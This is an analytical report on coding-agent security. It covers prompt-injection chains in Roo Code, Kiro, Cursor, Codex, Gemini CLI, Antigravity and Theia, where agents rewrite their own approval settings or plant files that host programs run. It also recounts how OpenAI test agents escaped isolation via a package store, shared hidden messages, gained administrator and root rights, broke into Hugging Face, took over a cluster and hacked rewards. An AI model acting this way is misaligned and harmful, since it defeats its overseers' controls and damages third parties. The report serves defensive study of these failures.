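Roo Code, an open-source coding agent that also runs in VS Code, had three related flaws within about ten weeks. In the first, from June 2025, the agent could write to a project file that listed its tool servers, add-on programs that give it more tools. The list includes the command that starts each server, so anyone who could edit it could run commands. *CVE-2025-53098* (2025), an entry in the OSV database of flaws in open-source software, gives the flaw a score of 8.1. Roo Code's developers fixed it in version 3.20.3.

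The second flaw, CVE-2025-53536, became public on 7 July, also with a score of 8.1. According to the CVE Program's *Roo Code allows Potential Remote Code Execution* (2025), the agent could write to VS Code's settings, which an attacker could use to execute code in several ways. One was to change which helper program the editor ran to check code. The attack worked only if the user had let Roo Code write files without approval, which Copilot's chain didn't require. Version 3.22.6 fixed the flaw.

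The developers had protected the settings folder, but VS Code can also keep project settings in another kind of file outside it. OSV's *CVE-2025-58372* describes how an attacker could use that file to plant tasks that ran when the user reopened the project. The developers fixed this in version 3.26.0, in September.

Roo Code's case shows that files other than permission settings can also act as policy. Copilot's settings file set what Copilot was allowed to do, while the files in the Roo Code advisories determined which programs the editor or the agent would start. The approval prompts could stay on throughout. Protecting only the permissions file would therefore miss all three Roo Code flaws.

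### Why Kiro had a similar flaw twice

Kiro is a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes two chains that Rehberger found on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released Kiro. In one, the agent could add to the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking. In the other, it could add a tool server, which Kiro started as soon as it saved the settings file. Rehberger advised AWS to require approval before Kiro wrote files and to move sensitive options from the project to the user's profile. AWS released a fixed version, 0.1.42, on 1 August.

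On 20 July 2026, a year after Rehberger's report, Nicole Fishbein of the security firm Intezer described a very similar chain in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026), based on joint work with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. They hid instructions on a web page, and Kiro followed them and added a tool server chosen by the attacker to its own configuration file. Kiro then reloaded the configuration file and ran the attacker's code. The developer had approved only a visit to the page. In some cases Kiro displayed a warning and asked for approval, but it reloaded the file whatever the developer answered.

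The attack succeeded within one or two attempts. That rate may overstate its reliability, because the developer in the demonstration asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, not just summarize it. Fishbein argues that a request for a summary would be enough, though the demonstration did not test this. Even the request to follow a setup guide did not authorize Kiro to install a program the developer had not seen.

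Part of the year between the two accounts is due to publishing delay. Fishbein and Segal reported the flaw on 11 February 2026, about six months after the first fix, and AWS told them on 3 April that it had deployed a fix. They confirmed that version 0.11.130 was safe.

AWS's description of the first fix suggests why the problem came back. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an AWS bulletin from October, says that Rehberger's chains had worked in both of Kiro's modes, Autopilot and Supervised. The new version required confirmation "when configured in Supervised mode". Autopilot, which interrupts the user less, was the default for projects that the user had marked as trusted, and Fishbein's tests included it. If the bulletin is accurate, the fix applied only to users who chose Supervised mode.

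Kiro's list of protected files also seems to have had a gap, since Fishbein found that Kiro guarded other files but not this one. The file was in the user's home folder, outside the project, so moving a policy out of the project, as Rehberger had recommended, does not help if the agent can also write to the new location. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), from 2 June, supports the explanation that the list was incomplete. It covers another type of file that Kiro could write without enough restriction and that the editor could run when someone opened a folder. AWS credited a different firm, Cymulate, with that report and fixed the flaw in version 0.11.

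AWS issued a CVE number for Cymulate's finding but not for Rehberger's or Fishbein's, so a count of CVEs understates the number of these flaws. AWS and Rehberger disagreed about how exposed users were. AWS wrote that the 2025 attack required "local system access" to insert the instructions. Rehberger had placed them in a source file, but pointed out that they could also arrive in an uploaded image or a tool's response. Fishbein later used a web page to show that an attacker did not need access to the victim's machine.

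### Eight agents, tested end to end

The advisories show that the flaw recurred, but not how common it was, because researchers usually publish only their successes. *Takedown*, the 2025 study by Lee and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST, is better evidence because the team applied the same analysis to all eight agents. They mapped each agent's tools and the places where outside text could enter, recorded the messages between agent and model during test tasks, and read the source code or reverse-engineered the program where they could. For some agents, part of the program ran on the vendor's servers, so the team could only observe how that part behaved.

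The team looked separately at how text enters each agent and how the agent calls tools, handles files and runs commands, then tried to chain the weaknesses together. An attack counted as an end-to-end exploit only if it began with text on the web and ended in either command execution or the theft of files from anywhere on the machine, without the user approving anything. All eight agents had at least one way in for hostile text, but the team completed the chain in only five, all under default settings. Later controls seem to have stopped the attacks on the other three.

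One of the five agents, which the paper calls A1, could rewrite a project file and switch off its own approval prompts. This was the Copilot flaw or one just like it. The vendor told the team that somebody had already reported the flaw. In a second agent, attackers could edit the file that starts tool servers.

Command parsing failed most often. Before an agent runs a line of text, it has to work out how many commands the line contains and whether each is on the approved list. The 15 issues break down as follows.

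| Component | Issues |
|---|---|
| Command parsing | 5 |
| Approval | 3 |
| File operations | 3 |
| Tool calling | 2 |
| List of approved commands | 1 |
| Display of diagrams | 1 |

The five parsing failures occurred in four agents. They matter to the Copilot chain because they give an attacker another way past the approval prompt without changing the settings. Cutting the policy edge would have stopped the chain in A1, but not a chain that disguised a forbidden command as an approved one.

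The ranking probably understates the role of bad policy, though, because Lee and colleagues left out findings that vendors regarded as intended behaviour and would not fix. A vendor can more easily call a loose default intended than a parsing error. For example, one of the eight agents ran commands without approval by default, and none of the 15 issues is from that agent.

Three agents let a model judge whether a command was safe enough to run without the user's approval, and one did so by default. In that agent, the model that proposed a command also determined whether it needed approval, so text that led the model to propose a harmful command could also lead it to mark the command as safe. The agent was again writing its own policy, but for each command rather than in a settings file. Anthropic's classifier, described earlier, avoids this weakness by giving the decision to a second model.

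### What the fix costs

The simplest fix would be to forbid agents from editing any settings, but developers often ask them to do so. Setting up a new project largely consists of writing configuration files, which is tedious work that people are glad to hand over. AWS advertises in Kiro's *ACP Integration, Help Agent, and Tool Improvements* that the help agent in Kiro's command-line version can create configuration files for the user.

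VS Code still lets the agent edit sensitive files, including its own settings, but asks the user first. In its account, GitHub warns that approving every tool call would be tedious. Edits to sensitive files, however, are much rarer than edits to ordinary code. The main doubt is whether people read the prompts. Anthropic found that users approve nearly all of them, which suggests that many don't, although a rare and specific warning may get more attention than frequent routine ones. Users can also turn the prompts off. In its current guidance, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, Microsoft cautions that automatic-approval modes can bypass the check on sensitive edits. The check also may not catch changes that the agent makes through commands or other tools.

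That last gap is difficult to close inside the editor. An agent that can run commands as the developer can alter any file the developer can, without using the editing tool that the check monitors. To close the gap completely, the operating system or a sandbox has to block the write. GitHub recommends running the agent in a container, an isolated environment on the developer's machine or in the cloud. The agent can still rewrite settings inside the container, but the container limits what it can reach afterwards.

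Another option is to separate preferences from permissions. Kiro's *Simplified Agent Creation, Granular Tool Trust and Session Settings* describes a tool that lets the agent change settings for the current session only. The changes stay in memory and do not alter the configuration files. This gives users much of the convenience and prevents a hostile change from persisting. It would not have stopped the Copilot chain, which needed only one session, unless the tool also blocked changes to approval settings.

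Blocking agents from editing their own permission settings seems to cause little inconvenience. Few tasks require an agent to expand its own rights, and a user who wants that can make the change by hand. The block also helps when there is no attacker. Rehberger expects that agents will eventually read their own documentation, learn how to approve their own commands and do so to finish a task. The same block would stop an agent from making that change.

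The broader kind of policy that the Roo Code case pointed to is more inconvenient for developers, since many ordinary project settings name a program to run. A developer may reasonably want an agent to choose the tool that formats or tests the code, but the file that records this choice can also start an attacker's program. Vendors therefore have to decide file by file which edits to restrict, and the list keeps growing. Kiro's *CLI changelog* records that version 2.26.0 of the command-line tool tightened approval for two more kinds of file write. A complete list would have to include the settings of other agents, because developers often run several in one project and, as Embrace The Red warned in 2025, one agent could loosen another's rules.

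## Files an agent writes and a more trusted program runs

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, once accepted project settings written for a different company's agent and ran the commands they listed. Cursor's agent worked inside a sandbox, but the part of the editor that read those settings did not. An attacker could get the agent to save such a file, which it was allowed to do, and did not have to break the sandbox or loosen the agent's permissions, as the attacker did in Copilot's case. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the attacker's command with the developer's rights.

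This was one of seven boundary failures that the firm Pillar Security published on 20 July 2026. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes failures in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed in its sandbox, and a host program later ran, loaded or trusted something the agent had written.

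### Seven failures in four groups

Four of the seven flaws involved project settings that work as code. Modern editors automatically look for the tools a project uses, scan its history and start its routine tasks. Besides the flaw with the other company's settings, Cursor had two more of this type. In one, a helper searched a project for the program that runs its code and started what it found, and the agent could alter that program. In the other, Cursor barred the agent from a sensitive folder but recognised the folder only by its usual name, so the agent could create an equivalent under another name, and a program on the host would act on it. The fourth flaw, in Antigravity, was broadly similar.

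In a separate failure, Codex ran commands without approval because they seemed only to read data. One of these commands could also write when given certain options. The agent used it to change a setting, which led the next approved command to start an outside program. Cohen and colleagues conclude that approving a command by name is too coarse. A policy has to consider the options, the folder, the settings in force and the side effects.

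Another weakness in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI was that an agent that could not write outside its project could use a background service to do it. Developers' computers often run such services with broad permissions. All three sandboxes started from "deny everything", which Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, considers the right design. But such a sandbox limits only what the agent's own process can request from the operating system, and the service runs as a different process.

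The remaining failure is the clearest exception to the claim that the sandbox held, because the fault was in the sandbox itself. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS blocked only the operations on a list, and the list was incomplete.

### Which flaws the vendors fixed

| Product | Findings that affected it | Fixed | Vendor's position on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 4 | 4 | |
| Codex | 2 | 1 | Informational, because a user must first allow access to the service |
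| Gemini CLI | 1 | 0 | The documentation already describes the risk |
| Antigravity | 2 | 0 | Valid, but difficult to exploit |

The findings add up to nine because one flaw affected three products. Pillar's summary marks that flaw as fixed, but Lisichkin's account of the replies shows that only Cursor changed its product. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* credits three vendors with patches, but the replies support only Cursor's and OpenAI's. Miner's review of 5 December 2026, *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, still found no fix listed for either Antigravity flaw. Cursor users need version 3.1.2 or later for the fixes whose version numbers Miner lists, and Codex users need 0.95.0.

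OpenAI had some basis for refusing to treat the shared flaw as a default escape, because the chain worked only with network access switched on. OpenAI says Codex now denies access to such services unless the user's settings allow it. The company still agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report. Cursor's version also needed network access, and Cursor settled on a severity of "high".

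### Does it matter that the developer must trust the project?

Google called both Antigravity reports "of exceptional quality" but downgraded them, saying an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a project containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web, Pillar responded that trusting a poisoned project is the everyday risk coding agents bring, since they routinely read text from strangers.

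An earlier Antigravity case supports Pillar. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) reports that the agent never finished loading if a user declined to trust a project. In ordinary VS Code, a user can decline and still do most kinds of work. If a product is useless without trust, nearly everyone will grant it, even careful users, so an analyst building an attack graph should give the user trusting the project a probability close to 1. The developer also makes this decision when opening the folder, but a web page or a new package may bring in hostile text an hour later.

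Anthropic made a similar argument about a flaw that Wiz's *GhostApproval* described in July 2026. Link files, which look like part of the project but point elsewhere, misled six coding agents about where they were writing. Anthropic replied that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Wiz objected that the approval prompt showed only the harmless-looking name, so the user had agreed to something else. Anthropic says it added a warning nine days before Wiz's report, though Wiz lists a later version as affected. AWS, Cursor and Google treated the same flaw as theirs to fix.

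Google still has a point about likelihood. Most projects that a developer opens are not hostile, and Pillar did not measure how often an agent would obey text hidden in one. Lisichkin's demonstrations of the shared flaw gave the agent its instructions directly because that was easiest to reproduce, though he asserts that hidden text would also work. Pillar therefore has strong evidence of what happens after an agent writes the file, but little evidence of how often an attacker could get it to do so. The resulting uncertainty about the total risk is a poor reason to leave the later steps open, since those are the steps a vendor can be certain of closing.

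### A missing location check in Eclipse Theia

Eclipse Theia is an open-source platform for building code editors, often ones that run on a server and open in a browser. On 24 July 2026, four days after Pillar's publication, a researcher reported a flaw in Theia that looks similar but starts with a different mistake. According to *Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write* (zenniskayy, 2026), Theia's agent could write files outside its project folder. Theia did not check the location the model supplied, and in Agent Mode it wrote the file without asking for confirmation.

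Theia's programmers had in fact written a check that rejected locations outside the project. Five of the agent's file tools didn't use it.

| Step | Cursor's settings flaw | Theia's flaw | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys hostile text | A new goal | A new goal | None that is reliable |
| The agent writes a file | Inside the project, as permitted | Outside the project, through a missing check | Cursor: approval for settings that start programs. Theia: a location check on every write |
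| A host program runs the contents | Code execution when the agent ends its turn | Code execution when the user next opens a command line | Refusing to run agent-written files automatically |
| The command uses the host program's rights | The developer's access | The access of the account that runs Theia's server | A less powerful account, which would limit the harm but not prevent it |

A correct location check stops the Theia chain but not the Cursor one, because the Cursor agent never left the permitted folder. Theia's flaw was an ordinary programming error with a routine fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-82217* (2026), published on 31 August, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 and lists versions from 1.73.0 until the fix in 1.75.0 as affected.

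zenniskayy also tested the first step, which Pillar's demonstration of the shared flaw skipped, by giving three models access to the vulnerable tool and a project document containing planted instructions. Nemotron 3 Super wrote a file outside the project, MiniMax M3 wrote one inside it, and Gemma 4 produced errors when it tried to call tools. Three models are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results show that the same product can be exploitable or apparently safe depending on which model a customer connects to it. zenniskayy concludes that the server has to enforce the limit whatever the model does.

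### One write can give both code execution and persistence

In a conventional break-in, an intruder first gets a command to run and then takes a second step to keep access, such as installing a program that starts with the machine. In the Theia case, a single write to a file that the command line reads at the start of each session did both. The attacker's code ran every time somebody opened a new session.

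Two rules in the style of MulVAL, the attack-graph program described earlier, show how little separates the two abilities:

`can_run_code_as(agent, user) :- can_write(agent, file), runs(program, file), runs_as(program, user)`

`persists_as(agent, user) :- can_write(agent, file), runs_each_session(program, file), runs_as(program, user)`

In both cases, the agent writes one file. Whether it also gains persistence depends on what another program, which may have been on the machine for years, does with that file. An evaluator who records only that the agent "wrote one file" is accurate but can't tell from that record which of the two rules applies.

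Closing the agent's session does not remove a command the agent has already written to a file, and restarting the editor may trigger that command. In Mindgard's case, code planted through one project ran at every later launch of Antigravity, even with no project open and before the user had answered any question about trust. The code remained after the program was completely uninstalled and reinstalled, so the user had to find the altered file and delete it by hand. Google first closed Mindgard's report as intended behaviour, then reopened it and passed it to the product team.

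A short test can also miss the danger of a planted file, because the host program may not read it until days later. Suppose, for illustration, that the program has a 20% chance of reading the file each day, independent of other days. The chance that it reads the file within ten days is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%, but a tester who watched for only one day would usually see nothing and might record the write as harmless.

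A file that a program rereads at each session makes an agent's temporary access nearly permanent. The monotonicity assumption in attack graphs, that attackers never lose access they have gained, is therefore closer to the truth here, although it overstates the danger from agents whose access expires.

### Confining the process and confining its output

Cohen and colleagues divide the boundary around an agent into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what unconfined programs later do with those writes. Most sandboxes deal with the first two. The operating system restricts the agent's process and usually any process it starts. When a separate program opens a file the agent saved, the operating system applies that program's restrictions instead, and an ordinary file contains no record that a confined agent wrote it.

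The host program is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Trusting a project's settings was reasonable for years, because the people who wrote them were usually the people who worked on the project.

An analyst can find the real boundary of an agent's access with the method that made attack graphs manageable. The analyst lists the agent, adds every program that runs code or follows instructions the agent can write, and repeats this step for each added program until the list stops growing. In the worst case, the agent's reach extends to the combined rights of everything on the list. The agent can gain this reach even if no program has excessive rights for its own job. In an invented example, an agent without network access writes a file that an editor's helper runs. The helper can reach the network and change the developer's code, which a company's build server may trust enough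 to package for customers.

The list has to include programs that take requests as well as those that read files. In the flaw shared by Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the agent's output was mostly requests to a background service, which a rule about files alone would not have covered.

A working sandbox still blocks an agent's direct routes out, which is why Pillar had to find a host program that would act on the agent's output for most of its escapes. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they conclude that an agent able to write what other systems will later read "was never sandboxed in the first place". Taken literally, this would mean that nobody can sandbox a coding agent, since its purpose is to write programs that somebody will run. It is more useful to distinguish output that a person chooses to run, perhaps after reading or testing it, from output that a program runs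 unasked. Developers expect the first kind, but in the Pillar cases programs ran the agent's output during ordinary use, without anyone deciding to run it.

### Protecting the places that host programs read

The least disruptive defence is to stop the agent from writing to places that host programs act on, or to ask the user first, which leaves ordinary coding unaffected. But the vendor must keep track of every such place, including those belonging to add-ons and to rival products whose settings its own editor accepts. Miner observes that as tools adopt one another's conventions, the list of files that can start a program grows and "nobody owns the whole list".

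In the last post of Pillar's series, Lisichkin (2026) points out that Antigravity already had a blocklist and the escape went through a gap in it. Adding the missing entry would repeat the approach that had just failed. An allowlist, which permits writes only to named places, is stronger because a forgotten entry blocks the agent instead of letting it through. Lisichkin expects an allowlist to be harder to maintain and to break real work in the first week. A new project consists largely of files no list could have named in advance.

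Google has extended Antigravity's protection since Pillar's research began. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, version 2.1.1, released on 22 June 2026, prompts the user before the agent touches certain sensitive folders, but only if strict mode is on. The reply does not connect the change to Pillar's findings.

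Where a vendor places the check matters as much as what it covers. Theia's check was optional and ran only if a tool's code called it. zenniskayy recommends repeating it immediately before the disk write, at a point every write must pass through, so that it also covers tools added later. The same check should resolve a link to its actual destination before allowing or blocking the write. This requires little beyond programming time, but it protects only against writes to the wrong place.

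### Discarding or reviewing the output

A stricter defence is to have the agent work on a copy of the project, so that nothing reaches the original until somebody accepts it. If the task was to answer a question or diagnose a fault, the user can keep the answer and delete the copy, along with anything planted in it. Deleting the copy is the surest way to prevent persistence through files, provided no host program acts on the copy first. It works badly for much coding work, where the user wants to keep the changed files.

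The alternative is to have users review changes, which requires their close attention. Anthropic found that users approve nearly all of the prompts they see, and a harmful line in a settings file can look like routine setup. The system must also hold the change back until the user decides. Wiz found agents that wrote to disk first and asked afterwards, so "reject" could only undo a write that a host program might already have used. And the review must show the write's true destination, which the link files concealed.

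Better tools may reduce the burden. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system designed for agents. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the baseline and had the same success rate. That is encouraging for convenience, but the number of interactions doesn't show whether users notice a malicious change among the few they are still asked about.

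Pillar also recommends recording whether each file came from the user, the original project or the agent. An editor could then act on the user's settings as usual and ask before acting on the agent's. This would spare people many prompts, but the record would have to survive copying, renaming and sharing with colleagues, and every host program would have to check it. Pillar has a commercial interest here, since it sells a product that tracks such handoffs and records when a host program runs something the agent wrote. That record helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't by itself prevent the run.

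### Giving host programs fewer rights

The remaining defence is to change the program that reads the agent's files. Lisichkin argues that no list of permitted writes will close the gap while a program outside the sandbox trusts files written by one inside it, and that the lasting fix is for editors to stop running agent-written settings automatically. Cohen and colleagues also propose running an editor's helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent wherever possible. A planted command would then run inside the sandbox and gain no access that the agent did not already have.

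This defence covers files that nobody thought to list, so it is the strongest one against the Pillar flaws, but it is also the most disruptive. Developers like projects that set themselves up when opened, and some helpers need the rights they have. For example, a helper that fetches a company's private code needs both network access and a credential. Many helpers come from other firms, so the editor's maker cannot simply rewrite them. Background services are harder still, because some exist to do things that ordinary programs are not allowed to do. Pillar advises denying the agent access to these services unless a task requires it, but a developer whose work depends on one will often have to grant access.

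If the agent, the editor's helpers and the services all move into one isolated environment, the developer doesn't have to sort them one by one, and anything the agent plants runs inside that environment. The developer does have to maintain the environment and decide which credentials to put there, since planted code could use them all. Finished work must still leave the environment, and the next program to read it may be a build server on another machine. Pillar considers that handoff easier to monitor than one on a laptop, because a company can log what its build server runs, whereas a local program may pick up an agent's file within microseconds.

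## From package downloads to control of a research cluster at OpenAI

On 19 July 2026, some of OpenAI's test agents took over a research cluster, a group of machines managed as one. OpenAI was already running the agents in isolated environments on its own servers. Ten weeks earlier, agents in these environments had been trying to finish training exercises with little outside help beyond package downloads. Along the way, some also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider steered the agents at any point. OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report on 26 August.

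### An exception for package downloads

Each agent worked in a container with a command line, a browser and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Most software depends on packages, ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. To keep the containers from contacting those registries directly, OpenAI ran its own package store using JFrog's Artifactory. The store fetched packages from the internet, kept copies and passed them on to the containers. In its first public account of the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and said package installation was its only network access.

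That exception created a possible way out, because the agents could contact the store and the store could contact the internet. In MulVAL's notation:

`can_reach(agent, internet) :- can_request(agent, store), can_reach(store, internet), relays(store, agent)`

The first two conditions were true by design, so the isolation depended on the third being false. That required that the store could do nothing for the agents except fetch packages.

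Many groups of agents also logged in to the store with the same credential, which let them save files there as well as download packages. An agent that only installs software doesn't need to save anything in the store. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work separately, but the others could read any file that one of them saved.

### Files left for other agents in May

On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. After a long search for a workaround, the agent tried to make the store fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

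Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It saved a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared credential allowed this, so the agents did not need a software flaw.

By 26 May, information from the board had helped agents find a flaw that let them choose an outside address for the store to contact. The store had become a confused deputy, using its own network access on behalf of agents that had none.

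### Administrator rights in June

On 11 June OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model that could read what earlier agents had left in the store, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which takes its timeline from the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Most of the later activity came from an internal research model that was trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and that OpenAI never intended to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

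On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use software flaws, discovered a flaw in how the store renewed credentials. It let them exchange the shared credential for an administrator's, and within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The exchange was privilege escalation, and the accounts gave the agents persistence because they would still work after the agents' runs ended. The agents then installed scripts that extend what the store can do, as administrators normally can, and by 29 June they were using these scripts to run commands.

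The agents overloaded the store, and it went down late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised account and the scripts, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they started a rebuilt store, having removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the functions that contained the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### Internet access on 8 July

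Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July, but another succeeded at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

By that afternoon the agents also had a new message board, even though OpenAI had taken away the credential that made the first one possible. The store let them create folders without logging in, so they wrote messages to each other in the folder names.

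On 9 July, two agents independently gained root, the highest level of rights, on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls did block the second agent when it tried to reach the internet from there, but it then got out through the store. In an attack graph, the two routes form an OR, meaning an attacker needs only one of them, so blocking the first did not change the outcome.

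The same day, agents began an attack that resembled the file-based escapes from coding assistants. They replaced the store's copy of a trusted container image, the package used to start a new container, with one they controlled. Any test machine that restarted from that image would have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, so the attack seems to have stopped before its final step.

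Between 10 and 13 July, agents used their internet access to break into Hugging Face. On 13 July they exploited another flaw to run commands on the rebuilt store and took its signing key. The store uses this key to mark credentials as genuine, so anyone who holds it can create administrator credentials.

### Cluster administration on 19 July

On 19 July, agents found that the machine running the store had a recently published flaw in its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They downloaded an existing attack, adapted it and gained root access to the machine, which let them leave the store's container and move to other systems.

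OpenAI could have known about this flaw in advance, unlike the flaws in the store. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* reports that CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited flaws in late August and recommended patching by 30 August. SecurityWeek found no other reports of attackers using it, so a company that patched only flaws with known attacks might have delayed patching this one.

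In a separate run that day, agents based on another internal model, which OpenAI had trained differently, found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store anyone could read without logging in. The material included the stolen signing key and the means to decrypt it. The key still worked after the runs that stole it had ended, and the agents used it to create a new administrator credential. OpenAI notes that agents able to do this did not need a hidden program to keep their access.

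Agents then became administrators of the cluster, but OpenAI's accounts don't make clear which run achieved this. The technical report describes it directly after describing the reuse of the leftover key. The Black Hat talk, which Willison quotes at length, presents a single chain from the kernel flaw through service accounts with too many permissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also connects the kernel flaw to the wider takeover and treats the leftover key as a separate event.

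According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 UTC, more than an hour before they gained root access to the machine at 15:59. If those times are right, patching the kernel might not have protected the secrets, which included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The agents also created load balancers, which direct incoming network traffic. These may have exposed part of the internal environment to the internet. An attack graph with a fixed set of network connections between machines would miss this step. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

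### Where a control could have broken the chain

OpenAI lists its fixes for the environment as a whole, so matching a control to each step involves some inference.

| What the agents gained | Lapse | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| A way to leave each other files, in May | A shared credential that could save as well as download | A separate, download-only credential for each agent |
| Internet access, in May and again on 8 July | The store would contact addresses that agents chose | A network rule limiting the store to approved package registries |
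| Administrator rights over the store, on 26 June | A flaw in the renewal of credentials | Blocking functions that agents did not need |
| Command execution on the store, by 29 June | Administrators could install scripts while the store was running | Switching off extension scripts |
| Root on the store's machine, on 19 July | A publicly known kernel flaw | A prompt patch, and a virtual machine between the store and the host |
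| New administrator credentials, on 19 July | Stolen keys left where anyone could read them | Closing access without a login, and replacing the signing key |
| Administration of the cluster, on 19 July | Service accounts with more rights than they needed | Least privilege for those accounts |

The August report describes two branches that both started at the package store. In the first, agents reached the internet through the store and went on to attack Hugging Face. In the second, which came later, agents took over the cluster, and OpenAI says this did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. In July, OpenAI had instead described a single chain in which agents moved through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access.

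The store was therefore the best place to intervene. Removing its live internet connection would have stopped it from relaying the agents' requests, but they could still have used it to share files and attack the cluster. Cutting off the agents' access to the store would have stopped both branches as OpenAI describes them, but it would have limited the agents to packages OpenAI had installed in advance. OpenAI eventually removed the store from this environment.

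JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) emphasises a different remedy, the speed of repair, which it calls "the leading security factor". It says OpenAI had a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. JFrog also released fixes for all its customers, which protects companies that had no part in the incident. But the timeline only partly supports JFrog's argument. OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Between 26 June and 13 July, the agents used at least three previously unknown flaws in the store, so repairing one quickly still left others for them to find. JFrog's other advice, to assume that agents will find and use anything they can reach, fits the events better.

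### Why the agents needed no attacker

The first two steps in May came from tasks that agents could not complete with what they had. The July tests contained many more such tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

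(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, although ExploitGym had warned that some might be impossible. The ratio reflects time as well as difficulty. An agent with an unsolved task has reason to keep working, and OpenAI found that the more reasoning agents did, the more likely they were to join the board.

OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. When a file was missing, they looked for another way to get it, whereas a contractor would probably ask the client for it. This persistence is useful when there is a permitted way to get the file, but otherwise it leads to overreach.

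Training had also rewarded this kind of overreach. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the behaviour that earns high scores is strengthened. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post on a social media site running inside its test environment. The post's "updated" time had to show an exact value, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had root rights. It used them to overwrite a system file that controls who may act as an administrator, and gave itself root access. It then changed the timestamp through a running process and received a reward.

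The agent completed a full escalation chain, but the only result was a changed time on a test post. Running the browser under an ordinary account would have stopped the chain. As in the Copilot case, the agent rewrote the rules that limited it. Here nobody had planted text to make it do so, and it was only trying to finish its task, much as Rehberger had predicted.

In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, copied the library and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI's companion summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the rewards "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. That caution is reasonable because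 OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

The message board then let agents build on one another's discoveries. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main July board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Sharing discoveries can greatly raise the chance that agents complete a long chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chain needs four discoveries and each agent has a 0.1% chance of making any one of them. A lone agent has a one-in-a-trillion chance of making all four. If 1,200 agents look for each discovery and share what they find, the chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, and the chance of getting all four is 0.70⁴ ≈ 0.24. The benefit may be smaller for real agents, because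 copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places and their chances are therefore not independent. Even so, keeping agents apart helps prevent escalation chains, and the shared credential had undermined that separation.

Goals also spread between agents through the board. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to act against a real company's systems, then proceeded when another agent posted a go-ahead. Much as in prompt injection, the agent treated text from an unauthorised source as an instruction, but here the source was another agent pursuing its own test. Some agents read the same board and refused to take part.

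Outside investigators examined only part of this history. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with the safety group Redwood Research, and three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the takeover on 19 July. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not query the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their account, though METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions except where noted. The evidence for the beginning and end of the chain therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. CrowdStrike, a security company hired as an adviser, helped validate key findings in that account.

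### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the chain before agents reached Hugging Face or took over the cluster. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

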